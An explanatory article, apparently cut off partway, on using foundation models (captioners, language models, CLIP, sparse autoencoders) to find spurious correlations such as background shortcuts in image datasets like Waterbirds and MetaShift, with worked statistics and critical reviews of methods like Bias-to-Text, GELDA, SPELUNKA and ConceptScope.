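# Finding spurious correlations in datasets with concept labels made by foundation models

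## What is a dataset shortcut, and why use foundation models to look for one?

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into classes from a training set, a collection of correctly labeled pictures. It can pick up any feature of those pictures that helps, including features that have nothing to do with what the class is. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a 2019 dataset of bird pictures divided into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear in front of water and most of the landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can score well using only the background.

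Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset from CUB, a collection of bird photographs that comes with an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

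| Class | Background | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training examples in total, with 56 in the smallest group. The full set of counts comes from a table in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), where the four training groups add up to the same total.

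The link between background and class in this table is a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a class label and a feature that does not define the class. Such a link may not hold in other data. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model uses, or could use, to predict the class. Each row of the table is a group, meaning the images that share a class and a value of the spurious feature.

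Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%, and it gets every one of the other 240 wrong. Average accuracy barely registers the problem because the groups where the rule fails are so small. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy: they compute accuracy separately for each group and take the lowest figure. (Some benchmarks fix in advance which group this is.)

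Real networks behave less crudely than the water rule, but the gap is still large. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way, by minimizing its average error. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, so the training figures gave no warning. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy slipped to 93.8% while worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. (They weighted the test average by the groups' shares of the training set, so it describes performance on data with the same skew.)

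This also happens in datasets without pasted images. The same paper trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Asgari and colleagues reported in 2022 that three landbird species in Waterbirds are wrongly labeled as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses these errors to explain an odd result, in which two training methods had higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately altered version of the data than on the original. Small differences between methods on this benchmark probably deserve little weight.

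### What a dataset contains and what a model uses

Anyone with the right labels can find the correlations in a dataset by counting, without training a classifier. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird.

Testing whether a trained model uses the correlation requires an experiment on the model. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, reports such an experiment on Waterbirds pictures. When the backgrounds were removed, an ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because pictures without backgrounds look unlike anything in the training set. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because the accuracy of a model retrained with the paper's method fell only from 96.0% to 78.5% on the same pictures.

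Two models trained on the same skewed data can also rely on the skew to very different degrees. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimizes the error on whichever group is doing worst. With careful tuning of both, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, even though the correlation in the training set was identical. So a strong correlation in a dataset makes a feature a candidate shortcut, but only a test of the model can show that the model depends on it.

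### What human labelling costs

To answer either question, someone must record whether each image contains the suspect feature. Waterbirds needed no such labeling because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves. Labeling ordinary photographs takes a lot of work, and CUB gives an idea of how much.

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and a list of 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These attributes are concepts, meaning properties of an image that a person can name. A concept label records whether a concept is present in an image. Labelling every attribute in every photograph takes about 3.7 million concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports that each image was labelled by one worker from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, who also recorded how certain they were. Some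 workers marked body and tail attributes in photographs that show only the bird's head.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found these labels too noisy to use directly and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. According to Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Koh and colleagues then kept only the concepts present in at least 10 species, which left 112 of the 312. Most later work uses this version.

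The vote removes random mistakes, but it also removes real variation. Where males and females of a species look different, the labels record only the plumage that is more common in the photographs. A bird whose legs are hidden still gets its species' leg colour. Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when they kept just the labels that workers had marked as definite, so carelessness among unsure workers cannot be the main cause of the disagreement. When later studies compare a machine's concept labels with the cleaned CUB labels, some of the apparent errors will be correct descriptions of the photographs.

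Besides the cost, Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023), in *A generative language annotation framework to reveal visual biases in datasets*, point out that a person has to choose the list of attributes before anyone can label them, and will overlook some. For example, CUB has hundreds of attributes for the bird but none for the background or for perching behaviour, although both are unevenly distributed across its photographs. Even millions of human labels for the listed attributes would not have revealed the background shortcut that Waterbirds made famous. Methods like group DRO also require someone to identify the shortcut feature in advance, because they require a group label for each training image and that feature defines the groups.

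### The models that take over the work

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that people use for many tasks without retraining it for each one. Five kinds matter for finding shortcuts, and they differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text | Text | GPT-3 |
| Image-text embedding model | Images and texts | A vector for each, all in one space, so that their similarity can serve as a score | CLIP |
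| Multimodal language model | An image and a question about it | An answer in text | LLaVA |
| Open-vocabulary detector | An image and a phrase naming an object | Boxes around matching objects, with confidence scores | Grounding DINO |
| Segmenter | An image and a hint about location, such as a box | The exact pixels of the object | SAM |

The language model addresses the blind spots by suggesting concepts to look for. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognizing a class and the things people most commonly see around it. GELDA, a system by Kabra and colleagues, needs only a caption for the whole collection, such as "a photo of a bird". It prompts GPT-3.5 for categories of attributes (habitat, plumage pattern, size) and then for examples within each category.

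The other models label the images with the concepts. Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA a question such as "Does the object have a sharp blade?" for every concept and every image, and recorded the answers as ones and zeros. GELDA uses different models for different kinds of concept. For objects, such as a coffee table, it uses a detector and accepts any detection with a confidence above 0.3. For properties of the whole picture, such as a colour scheme, it uses BLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. Because these scores have no natural cut-off between yes and no, GELDA accepts the best-scoring attribute only if it scores higher than a plain caption such as "a photo of a bird".

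Detectors and segmenters can also isolate an object so that another model describes the object and not its background. LLaVA tends to confuse the two, for example by answering that an opener lying on a wooden table is made of wood. Kim and colleagues added an optional step for such cases, in which a question-answering model names the main object, Grounding DINO draws a box around it, SAM cuts it out, and LLaVA answers again with the background removed.

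Foundation models take time to label a dataset. Labelling about 5,900 Waterbirds images for 428 concepts took Kim and colleagues 295 hours (about twelve days) on two consumer graphics cards, or roughly three minutes an image. This produced some 2.5 million labels without human labour, but they were much less accurate than a careful person's would be. A dataset of 1,105 images and 24 concepts took three hours.

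### Concept bottleneck models

Besides revealing correlations, concept labels can be used to train a classifier whose reasoning a person can inspect. One such classifier is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues define as two parts, written f(g(x)). The first part, g, predicts whether each concept in a list, such as webbed feet or a hooked beak, is present in an image x. The second part, f, predicts the class from those concept predictions alone.

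There are three ways to train f and g. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential version, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. The joint version trains both at once to minimize the class error plus λ times the concept error, so a smaller λ allows g's outputs to differ more from the true concept labels when that reduces the class error. On CUB, with 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues measured species error rates of 24.0% for the independent version and 19.9% for the joint one, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

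In return for the lost accuracy, a person can change a CBM's prediction by editing its concepts, with no retraining. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a zebra, where changing "has stripe" from yes to no can shift the prediction to "horse". Leaving "beach" off the list of concepts also seems a simple way to remove that shortcut, but it depends on how accurate the concept labels are. Park and colleagues found that flipping a random 20% of the labels on CUB cut species accuracy from 74% to 50%.

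It depends just as much on what passes through the bottleneck. In a soft CBM each concept is a score, such as 0.73 for "webbed feet", while in a hard CBM it is a yes or no. A score can carry extra information. If the "webbed feet" score is slightly higher whenever there is water in the picture, f can recover the background from concepts that mention only the bird. This is called leakage. Kim and colleagues classify CBMs as soft if they use CLIP similarities directly and as hard if they learn from yes-or-no labels.

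Hard concepts leave less room for leakage but don't rule it out. After the majority vote on CUB, every species has its own fixed pattern of 112 answers, and Saralajew and colleagues note that a model could recognize the species first and then reproduce its pattern. They also trained classifiers on the original per-image labels, without the photographs. The best of these named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used CBMs is over 70%. The labels are noisy and a photograph contains finer detail than yes-or-no labels, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but it is unclear where the rest of the CBMs' accuracy comes from.

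### From a list of concepts to a decision

Another benchmark often used alongside Waterbirds is the cats-and-dogs task from MetaShift, a collection of images sorted by context. In the training images, cats appear with a sofa or bed and dogs with a bench or bike, while in the test images both animals appear with a shelf. Kim and colleagues follow the convention of reporting accuracy on the dogs as the task's worst-group accuracy.

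ImageNet-Opener has two classes, can openers and letter openers, drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the training photographs, can openers usually appear with a can. The worst group, fixed in advance, is photographs of can openers without a can.

Pipelines that search such datasets mostly follow the same steps: propose, label, correlate, judge and act. A language model or a set of image captions proposes concepts, and another model labels the images for those concepts. The pipeline then measures how strongly each concept correlates with each class. On the Waterbirds training set, perfect labels for "water background" would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the class "waterbird", on a scale from −1 to 1. Webbed feet would also correlate with that class, but they are a real feature of many waterbirds, so someone or something has to judge which correlated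 concepts are shortcuts. The last step may be to drop a concept from a CBM, retrain a classifier or change the data. GELDA instead ends with a report for a person to read.

Papers in this field often describe their methods as working without human labels, which normally means without concept labels or group labels. Most of the methods still need class labels, because they look for correlations with the class. Some need more labels than their descriptions suggest. Kim and colleagues write of "nearly no human effort", but they used worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, and on Waterbirds that requires a group label for every validation image. Without class labels, GELDA can count how often an attribute occurs, but Kabra and colleagues needed the species labels in CUB to show that waterbird species appear more often against water.

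## How do captions and language models yield a list of suspect concepts?

Kim and colleagues build two lists for each dataset. GPT-3 writes the first, a list of concepts that should help tell the classes apart, without seeing any images. The second comes from captions of the training images and contains words associated with one of the classes in that dataset. The pipeline then drops any concept on the first list that resembles a word on the second.

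### The list from GPT-3

Kim and colleagues used four prompts to have GPT-3 list a class's important features, the things commonly seen around it, its superclasses (such as "mammal" for cats and dogs), and the visual features that distinguish one class from the other. After removing concepts that were too similar to each other or to a class name, they had 28 concepts for MetaShift and 47 for ImageNet-Opener. They wanted a richer list for Waterbirds, so they first had GPT-3 name subclasses of each class, which gave 171 species, and then subclasses of those, which gave 1,852. The resulting list had 444 concepts.

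The prompt about surroundings adds objects that are not part of the class, such as a mailbox and a printer for the openers or a litter box for the cats. Any of these could be a shortcut. But GPT-3 can list only what usually surrounds a cat, and a shortcut may occur by chance in a single dataset. Of the four objects planted in MetaShift's training images, GPT-3's list includes the bed (as "a cat bed") but not the sofa, bench or bike.

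### From captions to keywords

Kim and colleagues caption the images by prompting LLaVA with "Describe the image in a sentence." They then give GPT-3 each caption with three worked examples, and it returns the key phrases. In one of the examples for MetaShift, a caption about a cat on a couch becomes "cat, sleeping on a couch, resting on a pillow".

A program splits these phrases into single words, removes the prepositions and adds the class name to each image's list. The N different words across all the lists form the vocabulary. Each image becomes a row of N ones and zeros, with a one for every word on its list.

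Splitting the phrases loses some information. The word "wood" could refer to a letter opener's handle or to the table it is lying on, and only the table is part of the background.

The worked examples in the prompts also mention several things that the method later flags, including a can of food, a bed, a laptop computer and a bamboo plant. This probably matters little, because GPT-3 has to extract nearly every noun anyway. But whoever wrote the prompts evidently knew what the datasets contained, so these runs don't quite test the method on unfamiliar data.

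### The point-biserial coefficient

Kim and colleagues then measure how strongly each word is associated with each class. They use the point-biserial correlation coefficient, which relates a yes-or-no variable (whether an image belongs to the class) to a numerical one (the image's entry for the word).

Let n₁ be the number of images in the class, n₀ the number outside it and n the total. M₁ and M₀ are the average entries in those two sets, and s is the standard deviation of the entries over all n images. The coefficient is

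r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(n₁n₀) / n

It runs from −1 to 1. Since every entry is 0 or 1, M₁ is simply the share of the class's images that have the word, and M₀ is the share among the other images. Everything in the formula therefore follows from four counts:

| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| In the class | a | b |
| Not in the class | c | d |

In terms of these counts,

- M₁ − M₀ = (ad − bc) / ((a + b)(c + d))
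- s = √((a + c)(b + d)) / n
- √(n₁n₀) / n = √((a + b)(c + d)) / n

When these go into the formula, the n's cancel and leave

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This is the phi coefficient, the usual correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The 0.87 for perfect background labels on Waterbirds is also a phi coefficient.

Suppose a dataset has 100 landbirds and 100 waterbirds, and "tree" appears in the captions of 60 landbirds and 10 waterbirds. Then a = 60, b = 40, c = 10 and d = 90, so the coefficient for "tree" and "landbird" is (5,400 − 400) / √(100 × 100 × 70 × 130), or about 0.52. Because there are only two classes, the coefficient for "tree" and "waterbird" is about −0.52.

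The coefficient depends on the relative sizes of the classes as well as the gap between 60% and 10%. If the classes had the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, the same two percentages would give 0.42. Rare words score low even if they appear in only one class's captions. With classes of equal size, a word that appears in 5% of that class's captions would get only 0.16, and it would have to appear in about 8% to reach 0.2.

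### The words it flags

Kim and colleagues publish every word with a coefficient of at least 0.2. Unlike their list, the table separates words for surroundings and nearby things from the rest.

| Dataset | Class | Surroundings and nearby things | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | tree 0.58, bamboo 0.27, plant 0.24, path 0.23 | perched 0.50, surrounded 0.39, green 0.24, small 0.23 |
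| Waterbirds | Waterbird | water 0.46, background 0.27, beach 0.27, ship 0.26 | bird 0.27, body 0.27, large 0.24, seagull 0.24, duck 0.21, standing 0.20 |
| MetaShift | Cat | computer 0.44, bed 0.32, couch 0.24 | kitty 0.96, dark 0.35, laying 0.33 |
| MetaShift | Dog | women 0.35, leash 0.32, bike 0.25, frisbee 0.23, benches 0.20 | puppy 0.97, walking 0.30, small 0.27, catching 0.20, jumping 0.20 |
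| ImageNet-Opener | Can opener | can 0.39, person 0.22 | opener 0.24 |
| ImageNet-Opener | Letter opener | surface 0.20 | knife 0.52, wood 0.28, gold 0.27, design 0.26 |

The table includes the known shortcuts of all three benchmarks and some candidates that the benchmarks' makers did not plant, such as the computers near the cats. Many of the other words are not shortcuts. For example, "kitty" and "puppy" are other names for the classes, and a duck is a member of the waterbird class.

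These coefficients are unlikely to be due to chance. With about 1,100 images, as in MetaShift, an unrelated word would typically have a coefficient within about 0.03 of zero. So the words are correlated with the classes in the captions. It is less certain that the things they name are as strongly correlated with the classes in the images.

In MetaShift, the planted objects score lower than expected. If the two classes were the same size, with half of the cats and none of the dogs on a bed, perfect labels would give "bed" a coefficient of 0.58. The reported coefficient is 0.32, most likely because many captions do not mention the bed. "Computer" and "women" both score higher than any of the four planted objects.

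The choice of threshold therefore matters. Kim and colleagues use 0.2 for the published list but 0.3 when they illustrate the method on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25 cuts the flagged words from 16 to 11 and drops "couch" and "benches". At 0.33, none of the four planted objects is flagged. The pipeline then removes no concepts from GPT-3's list, and the final classifier's worst-group accuracy is 75.2% instead of 78.0%. The paper gives no rule for setting the threshold on a dataset whose shortcuts are unknown.

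### Adding up synonyms

Captions can use different words for the same thing, which splits its correlation among those words. Kim and colleagues therefore merge words that have similar text embeddings and add the words' coefficients, although the sum is not a correlation.

Suppose again that there are 100 cats and 100 dogs. If 30 cat captions contain "sofa", another 30 contain "couch", and no dog caption contains either, each word has a coefficient of 0.42, and the two add up to 0.84. But the coefficient for "sofa or couch", which appears in 60 cat captions, is 0.65. A sum can even exceed 1. If three synonyms each appeared in a third of the cat captions and in no dog captions, their coefficients would add up to 1.34.

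Adding the coefficients of synonyms favours things with many names, because they pass the threshold more easily. Merging the synonyms first would easily avoid this bias. An image would get a one if its list contained any of them, and a single coefficient would then be computed for the merged concept. The published list does not mark which of its values are sums.

### Naming the attributes first

Kabra and colleagues built GELDA, which takes its concepts from a language model alone, without captioning the images. They first ask GPT-3.5 for N categories and then for M examples of each, because asking for attributes directly covered too few visual concepts. GPT-3.5's answers vary from run to run, so they repeat each prompt several times and keep the most frequent answers.

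GPT-3.5 also decides, category by category, whether the detector (a model called OWLv2) or BLIP does the labelling.

To choose N and M, Kabra and colleagues checked how many of the human-labelled attributes in three datasets closely matched an item on GPT-3.5's list. Longer lists matched more attributes but became repetitive, so the team settled on ten categories with five examples each. GPT-3.5 still missed several of the human-labelled attributes, and some of its suggestions were useless. For example, it listed computer-vision techniques such as edge detection as "features" of a car, and included "square" and "pentagon" among the shapes of a bird.

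The labels led to some plausible findings. In Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, luxury brands appear less often in parking lots and at petrol stations than in garages. BLIP labelled over 60% of the cars as brand new.

Kabra and colleagues also tested the labels using AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with an attribute than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On CUB, BLIP averaged 0.70, with 0.79 for a bird's primary colour but only 0.54 for the shape of its wings. Its labels matched people's well for habitats but much less well for styles of clothing. People also disagreed with each other about the clothing, and about a third of those images had no majority answer. Kabra and colleagues recommend GELDA for a quick first look at a dataset but warn against replacing human annotators with it.

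GELDA has a clear advantage over captions because a model checks every image for every attribute, including those a caption would leave out. But BLIP can choose only from the five options in a category. For bird habitats these are forest, wetland, desert, coastal and urban, so a bird in a meadow must get one of these labels or none. GELDA would also be unlikely to find the computers in MetaShift, because computers have no obvious connection to the phrase "a photo of a cat".

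### Keywords from a classifier's mistakes

Neither of these methods looks at what a trained classifier does. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, by Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023; a different team from Kim, Wang and Qiu), introduces Bias-to-Text, which starts from the images that a classifier gets wrong. For each class, the method captions the misclassified validation images with a model called ClipCap. A keyword-extraction program then picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions.

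Some of these keywords, such as "bird", would turn up in captions of any bird photograph. To filter them out, Bias-to-Text uses CLIP to compare each keyword a with the images the classifier got wrong and the images it got right:

score(a) = average similarity of a to the misclassified images − average similarity of a to the correctly classified images

A high score means that the keyword is more similar to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. The score is the difference between two cosine similarities, so it cannot exceed 2, but the published scores go up to 3.61 on Waterbirds, presumably because they were multiplied by 100.

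Kim, Mo and colleagues tried this on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For waterbirds, the best keywords were "bamboo forest" (3.61), "bamboo" (2.85), "forest" (2.27) and "woods" (2.24). For landbirds, they included "seagull" (3.10), "beach" (2.45) and "water" (1.51). These are the reverse of the words in the table above because a keyword here describes the setting where the classifier fails. For example, "forest" is a keyword for waterbirds because the classifier tends to misclassify waterbirds in forests.

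The keyword "seagull" is odd, since gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset. ClipCap may have called a landbird a seagull because it was on a beach. If so, the captioner relied on the same shortcut as the classifier.

High scores tend to mark groups with low accuracy. For the waterbird class, Kim, Mo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and a measure of how well the classifier does on images that fit the keyword. In a fuller list in the same paper, the classifier got 75.6% of waterbirds right overall but only 41.7% of the images for the keyword "tree". The scores on that list differ somewhat from those above, and "bamboo" is missing from it, so the exact output is not very stable. A higher score also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. For blond people in CelebA, "man" scored 1.22 and "player" only 0.42, but accuracy was 38.2% on the images for "man" and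 27.8% on those for "player".

The method also found candidates in larger datasets without planted shortcuts. When CLIP classified ImageNet images, it often mistook ants for bees, and the keywords included "flower". CLIP's accuracy on ants was 30.0% overall and 20.9% on the images for "flower".

Bias-to-Text starts from a model's errors, so it gives more direct evidence that a shortcut affects the model than a dataset correlation does. An ordinarily trained network may make no errors on its training set, so the errors have to come from other images. If every cat in those images is also on a sofa or bed, a classifier that relies on the furniture will make no mistakes because of it.

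### Comparing a model's top-ranked images with the rest

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies captions to image search, where there may be no classes. It examines which images an image-text model such as CLIP ranks highest for a query. For example, a search for "person" in a set of portraits might rank smiling people first.

SPELUNKA first captions every image with BLIP. A language model, Llama 3.1, then extracts objects and descriptions of at most two words each from the captions. The paper calls these entities. A clustering program merges entities with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". Parent and colleagues keep only entities that appear at least ten times. As in Kim, Wang and Qiu's pipeline, each image becomes a row of ones and zeros.

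The model under study then ranks the images by how well they match the query. For each entity e, SPELUNKA computes

Δ(e) = share of the k top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

A positive Δ means that the model favours images with the entity. Δ is closely related to the coefficient that Kim, Wang and Qiu use. If the images of a class replaced the top-ranked images, Δ would equal (M₁ − M₀) times the share of images outside the class.

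To check whether a difference could be due to sampling chance, Parent and colleagues resample their images with replacement 1,000 times and recompute Δ each time. They report an entity if the 95% interval excludes zero and, in most of their results, the difference is at least 5 percentage points. This is more careful than using a fixed threshold alone, but the interval doesn't account for captioning errors, and the paper describes no correction for testing many entities at once.

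In a search of FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person" with a model called AIMv2, some entities were much more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole set: "Asian woman" by 18.7 percentage points, "Asian man" by 16.9 and "smiling" by 12.3. To check that these differences came from the models and not from FairFace, Parent and colleagues repeated the search on UTKFace, another face collection. The difference kept its sign in 14 of the 15 entity-model pairs they could compare. The exception was "smiling" for one version of CLIP, which went from −8.7 points to +2.0. Some of the agreements are weak. For example, the difference for "shirt" kept its sign but shrank from 6.1 points to 0.4.

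Parent and colleagues also tested SPELUNKA on a feature they had added themselves. They turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white, then searched the set for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 images was black and white, which would happen about once in a million times if colour made no difference. SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the entity with the strongest bias. When the researchers removed the black-and-white direction from the query's vector, black-and-white images appeared in the results about as often as in the whole set.

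On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent entities in the test images. This confirms that captions mention the backgrounds, but it doesn't show that the method can discover a link between background and bird type, because the test set is balanced and has no such link.

For each of six queries in four datasets, Parent and colleagues took the 16 entities with the largest differences and measured how similar each image was to each entity in CLIP's vector space. They then trained a classifier on these similarities to predict which images were in the top 5% for the query. The paper's main result is an average AUROC of 0.93, with a range of 0.87 to 0.97. SPELUNKA beat all the adapted older methods in the comparison when each used 16 features. With only two features on a jewellery search, SPELUNKA scored 0.56, close to guessing.

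This result is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it may seem, because CLIP's ranking for a query comes from the same vector space as the similarities that predict it. Sixteen unrelated words might also predict the ranking fairly well. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen words, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.93 comes from picking the right entities. The black-and-white experiment is better evidence that the method finds real preferences.

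| Method | Where the words come from | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Wang and Qiu | Captions of all training images | How often a word appears inside and outside a class | Class labels |
| GELDA | A language model | How often an attribute appears, overall or by class | A description of the collection, and class labels for correlations |
| Bias-to-Text | Captions of misclassified images | Similarity to a classifier's mistakes and successes | A trained classifier and class labels |
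| SPELUNKA | Captions of all images in a set | How often an entity appears among top-ranked images and in the whole set | A model that ranks images, and a query |

### What captions miss

A one-sentence caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the methods that count words treat everything left out as absent. Suppose the 60 landbirds and 10 waterbirds in the earlier example are all the birds with a tree in the picture, and the captioner mentions the tree only half of the time. The coefficient then falls from 0.52 to 0.33. A feature with a true coefficient of 0.3 could easily drop below the threshold in this way. (Parent and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, captioning errors leave the direction of a difference intact.)

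What a caption mentions also depends on the captioner. Kim, Mo and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on Waterbirds with five captioners. All five produced the keywords "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but only ClipCap produced "lake" and "rainforest", while three of the others produced "ocean". The team suggests combining several captioners to get a wider range of keywords. Parent and colleagues found broadly similar results when they compared BLIP with LLaVA and with the 2025 model Qwen3-VL. They still warn that the entities depend on the quality of the captions.

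Merging synonyms solves only part of the problem of varying wording. In the Waterbirds results of Kim, Wang and Qiu, the land background is split across "tree", "bamboo", "plant", "path" and perhaps "green". These words all describe the same shortcut, but a program that merges synonyms would keep them separate because they aren't synonyms. This may be the main reason the best single word reaches only 0.58, when perfect background labels would give 0.87. A person reading the list would probably see what the words have in common, but a program that handles one word at a time would not.

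Some features have no obvious name. When Kim, Mo and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to photographs with artificial frost on them, the keywords were "room", "glass" and "window", presumably because the frosted pictures looked like views through a window. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, one keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". The wardrobes were in dark rooms in poorer households. In both cases the keywords point to a real problem, but someone has to look at the images to identify it.

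Specialized images are harder still to caption. ClipCap's captions of chest X-rays included "broken nose", and its captions of aerial photographs were as vague as "city from the air". A captioner trained on medical images would presumably do better on the X-rays. But a classifier can also learn from a faint compression pattern or a slight colour cast left by one camera, and even a very good captioner is unlikely to mention those.

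## How can suspect concepts be found from image embeddings or model errors?

CLIP turns a photograph into vectors that hold far more detail than a one-sentence caption. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for concepts in those vectors and uses a language model only to name them. Other methods look for shortcuts in a trained classifier's weights or mistakes.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

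ConceptScope uses a version of CLIP that divides each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. CLIP produces a vector z of 1,024 numbers for each patch and another for the whole image. A single number in z rarely stands for anything a person could name, because CLIP spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites z as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Its encoder computes 32,768 feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild z from them:

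f(z) = ReLU(W_enc z)

SAE(z) = W_dec f(z)

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes

L = ‖z − SAE(z)‖² + λ‖f(z)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, so the network learns to reconstruct each patch from only a few active features. A larger λ makes the features sparser. (The paper's formula puts the penalty on z, which must be a mistake, since training can't change z.) Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, without class labels.

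Averaging a feature's activation over all the patches gives one score for the whole image, but it favours backgrounds and other large things. If a "sand" feature has an activation of 2 on half of the patches and 0 on the rest, the image scores 1 for sand. If a "dog collar" feature has an activation of 2 on only four patches and 0 on the rest, the image scores about 0.03 for dog collar.

Choi and Lim drop any feature whose score never exceeds 0.5 in any training image, because they found that such features had no clear meaning. This step might remove a feature for something that is always small. They also drop features that are active in too many images to mean much. That leaves 3,103 features, about a tenth of the original set.

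GPT-4o names each feature from the five images with the highest scores, with everything except the active patches blacked out. The prompt asks for the shared concept in two or three words. The names include "knitted fabric" and "yellow objects", and naming all 3,103 features cost about $7. Later steps use only the activations, so a bad name can mislead a reader but doesn't affect which features the method flags.

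To check the names, Choi and Lim had LLaVA-NeXT name the features too. The two models' names had an average similarity of 0.86 in one of OpenAI's text-embedding spaces. But "textured" and "knitted fringe" scored 0.81 on the same scale, so 0.86 may not mean very close agreement. Also, the top five images show only what activates a feature most strongly. The feature may respond more weakly to other things, and those weak responses still count in the averages.

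### What ConceptScope finds in ordinary datasets

ConceptScope masks parts of the images to separate features of the class from features of its surroundings, then flags the surrounding features that are most active in the class. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. The method also linked necklaces to mannequins, bridegrooms to East Asian settings and balance beams to gymnastics competitions. In SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, it linked ice rinks to New York City. A language model would probably suggest gymnastics competitions for balance beams, but it would be less likely to suggest New York City for ice rinks.

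Choi and Lim also tested whether the flagged surroundings affect classifiers' accuracy. They sorted ImageNet's validation images into four groups, according to whether the class's own features and its flagged surroundings were more or less active than the average in training. Across 34 pretrained classifiers, accuracy tended to be highest when both were above average, lower when only the class's own features were, and lowest when neither was. This suggests the classifiers benefit from the surroundings even when the object is clear. But photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle.

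Once trained, the autoencoder works on other datasets without retraining, as long as CLIP represents their contents well. Choi and Lim recommend training a new one for material such as medical images. The autoencoder's features can be very specific, with separate ones for "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets". It could therefore split one shortcut across several features, much as captions split the land background in Waterbirds into "tree", "bamboo" and "path".

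### Concepts near a classifier's weights

A list of features in a dataset doesn't show which of them a classifier has learned. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method meant to identify the learned features from the classifier's weights. Earlier versions of the paper called the method WASP.

In CLIP's shared space, the vector for the words "fire truck" can act as a simple fire-truck detector. BEE uses one such vector as the starting weights for each class, then trains these weights on the dataset while leaving CLIP unchanged (linear probing). Each training image pulls the weights of its own class towards the image's vector and pushes the other classes' weights away. If many photographs of fire trucks include firefighters, the "fire truck" weights also move towards firefighters. Because the weights remain in CLIP's space, BEE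 can compare them with the vector for any phrase.

BEE captions the images with a model called GIT-Large, then extracts short phrases from the captions as candidates. It uses the weights only to rank these phrases, so it can't find a shortcut that doesn't appear in the captions.

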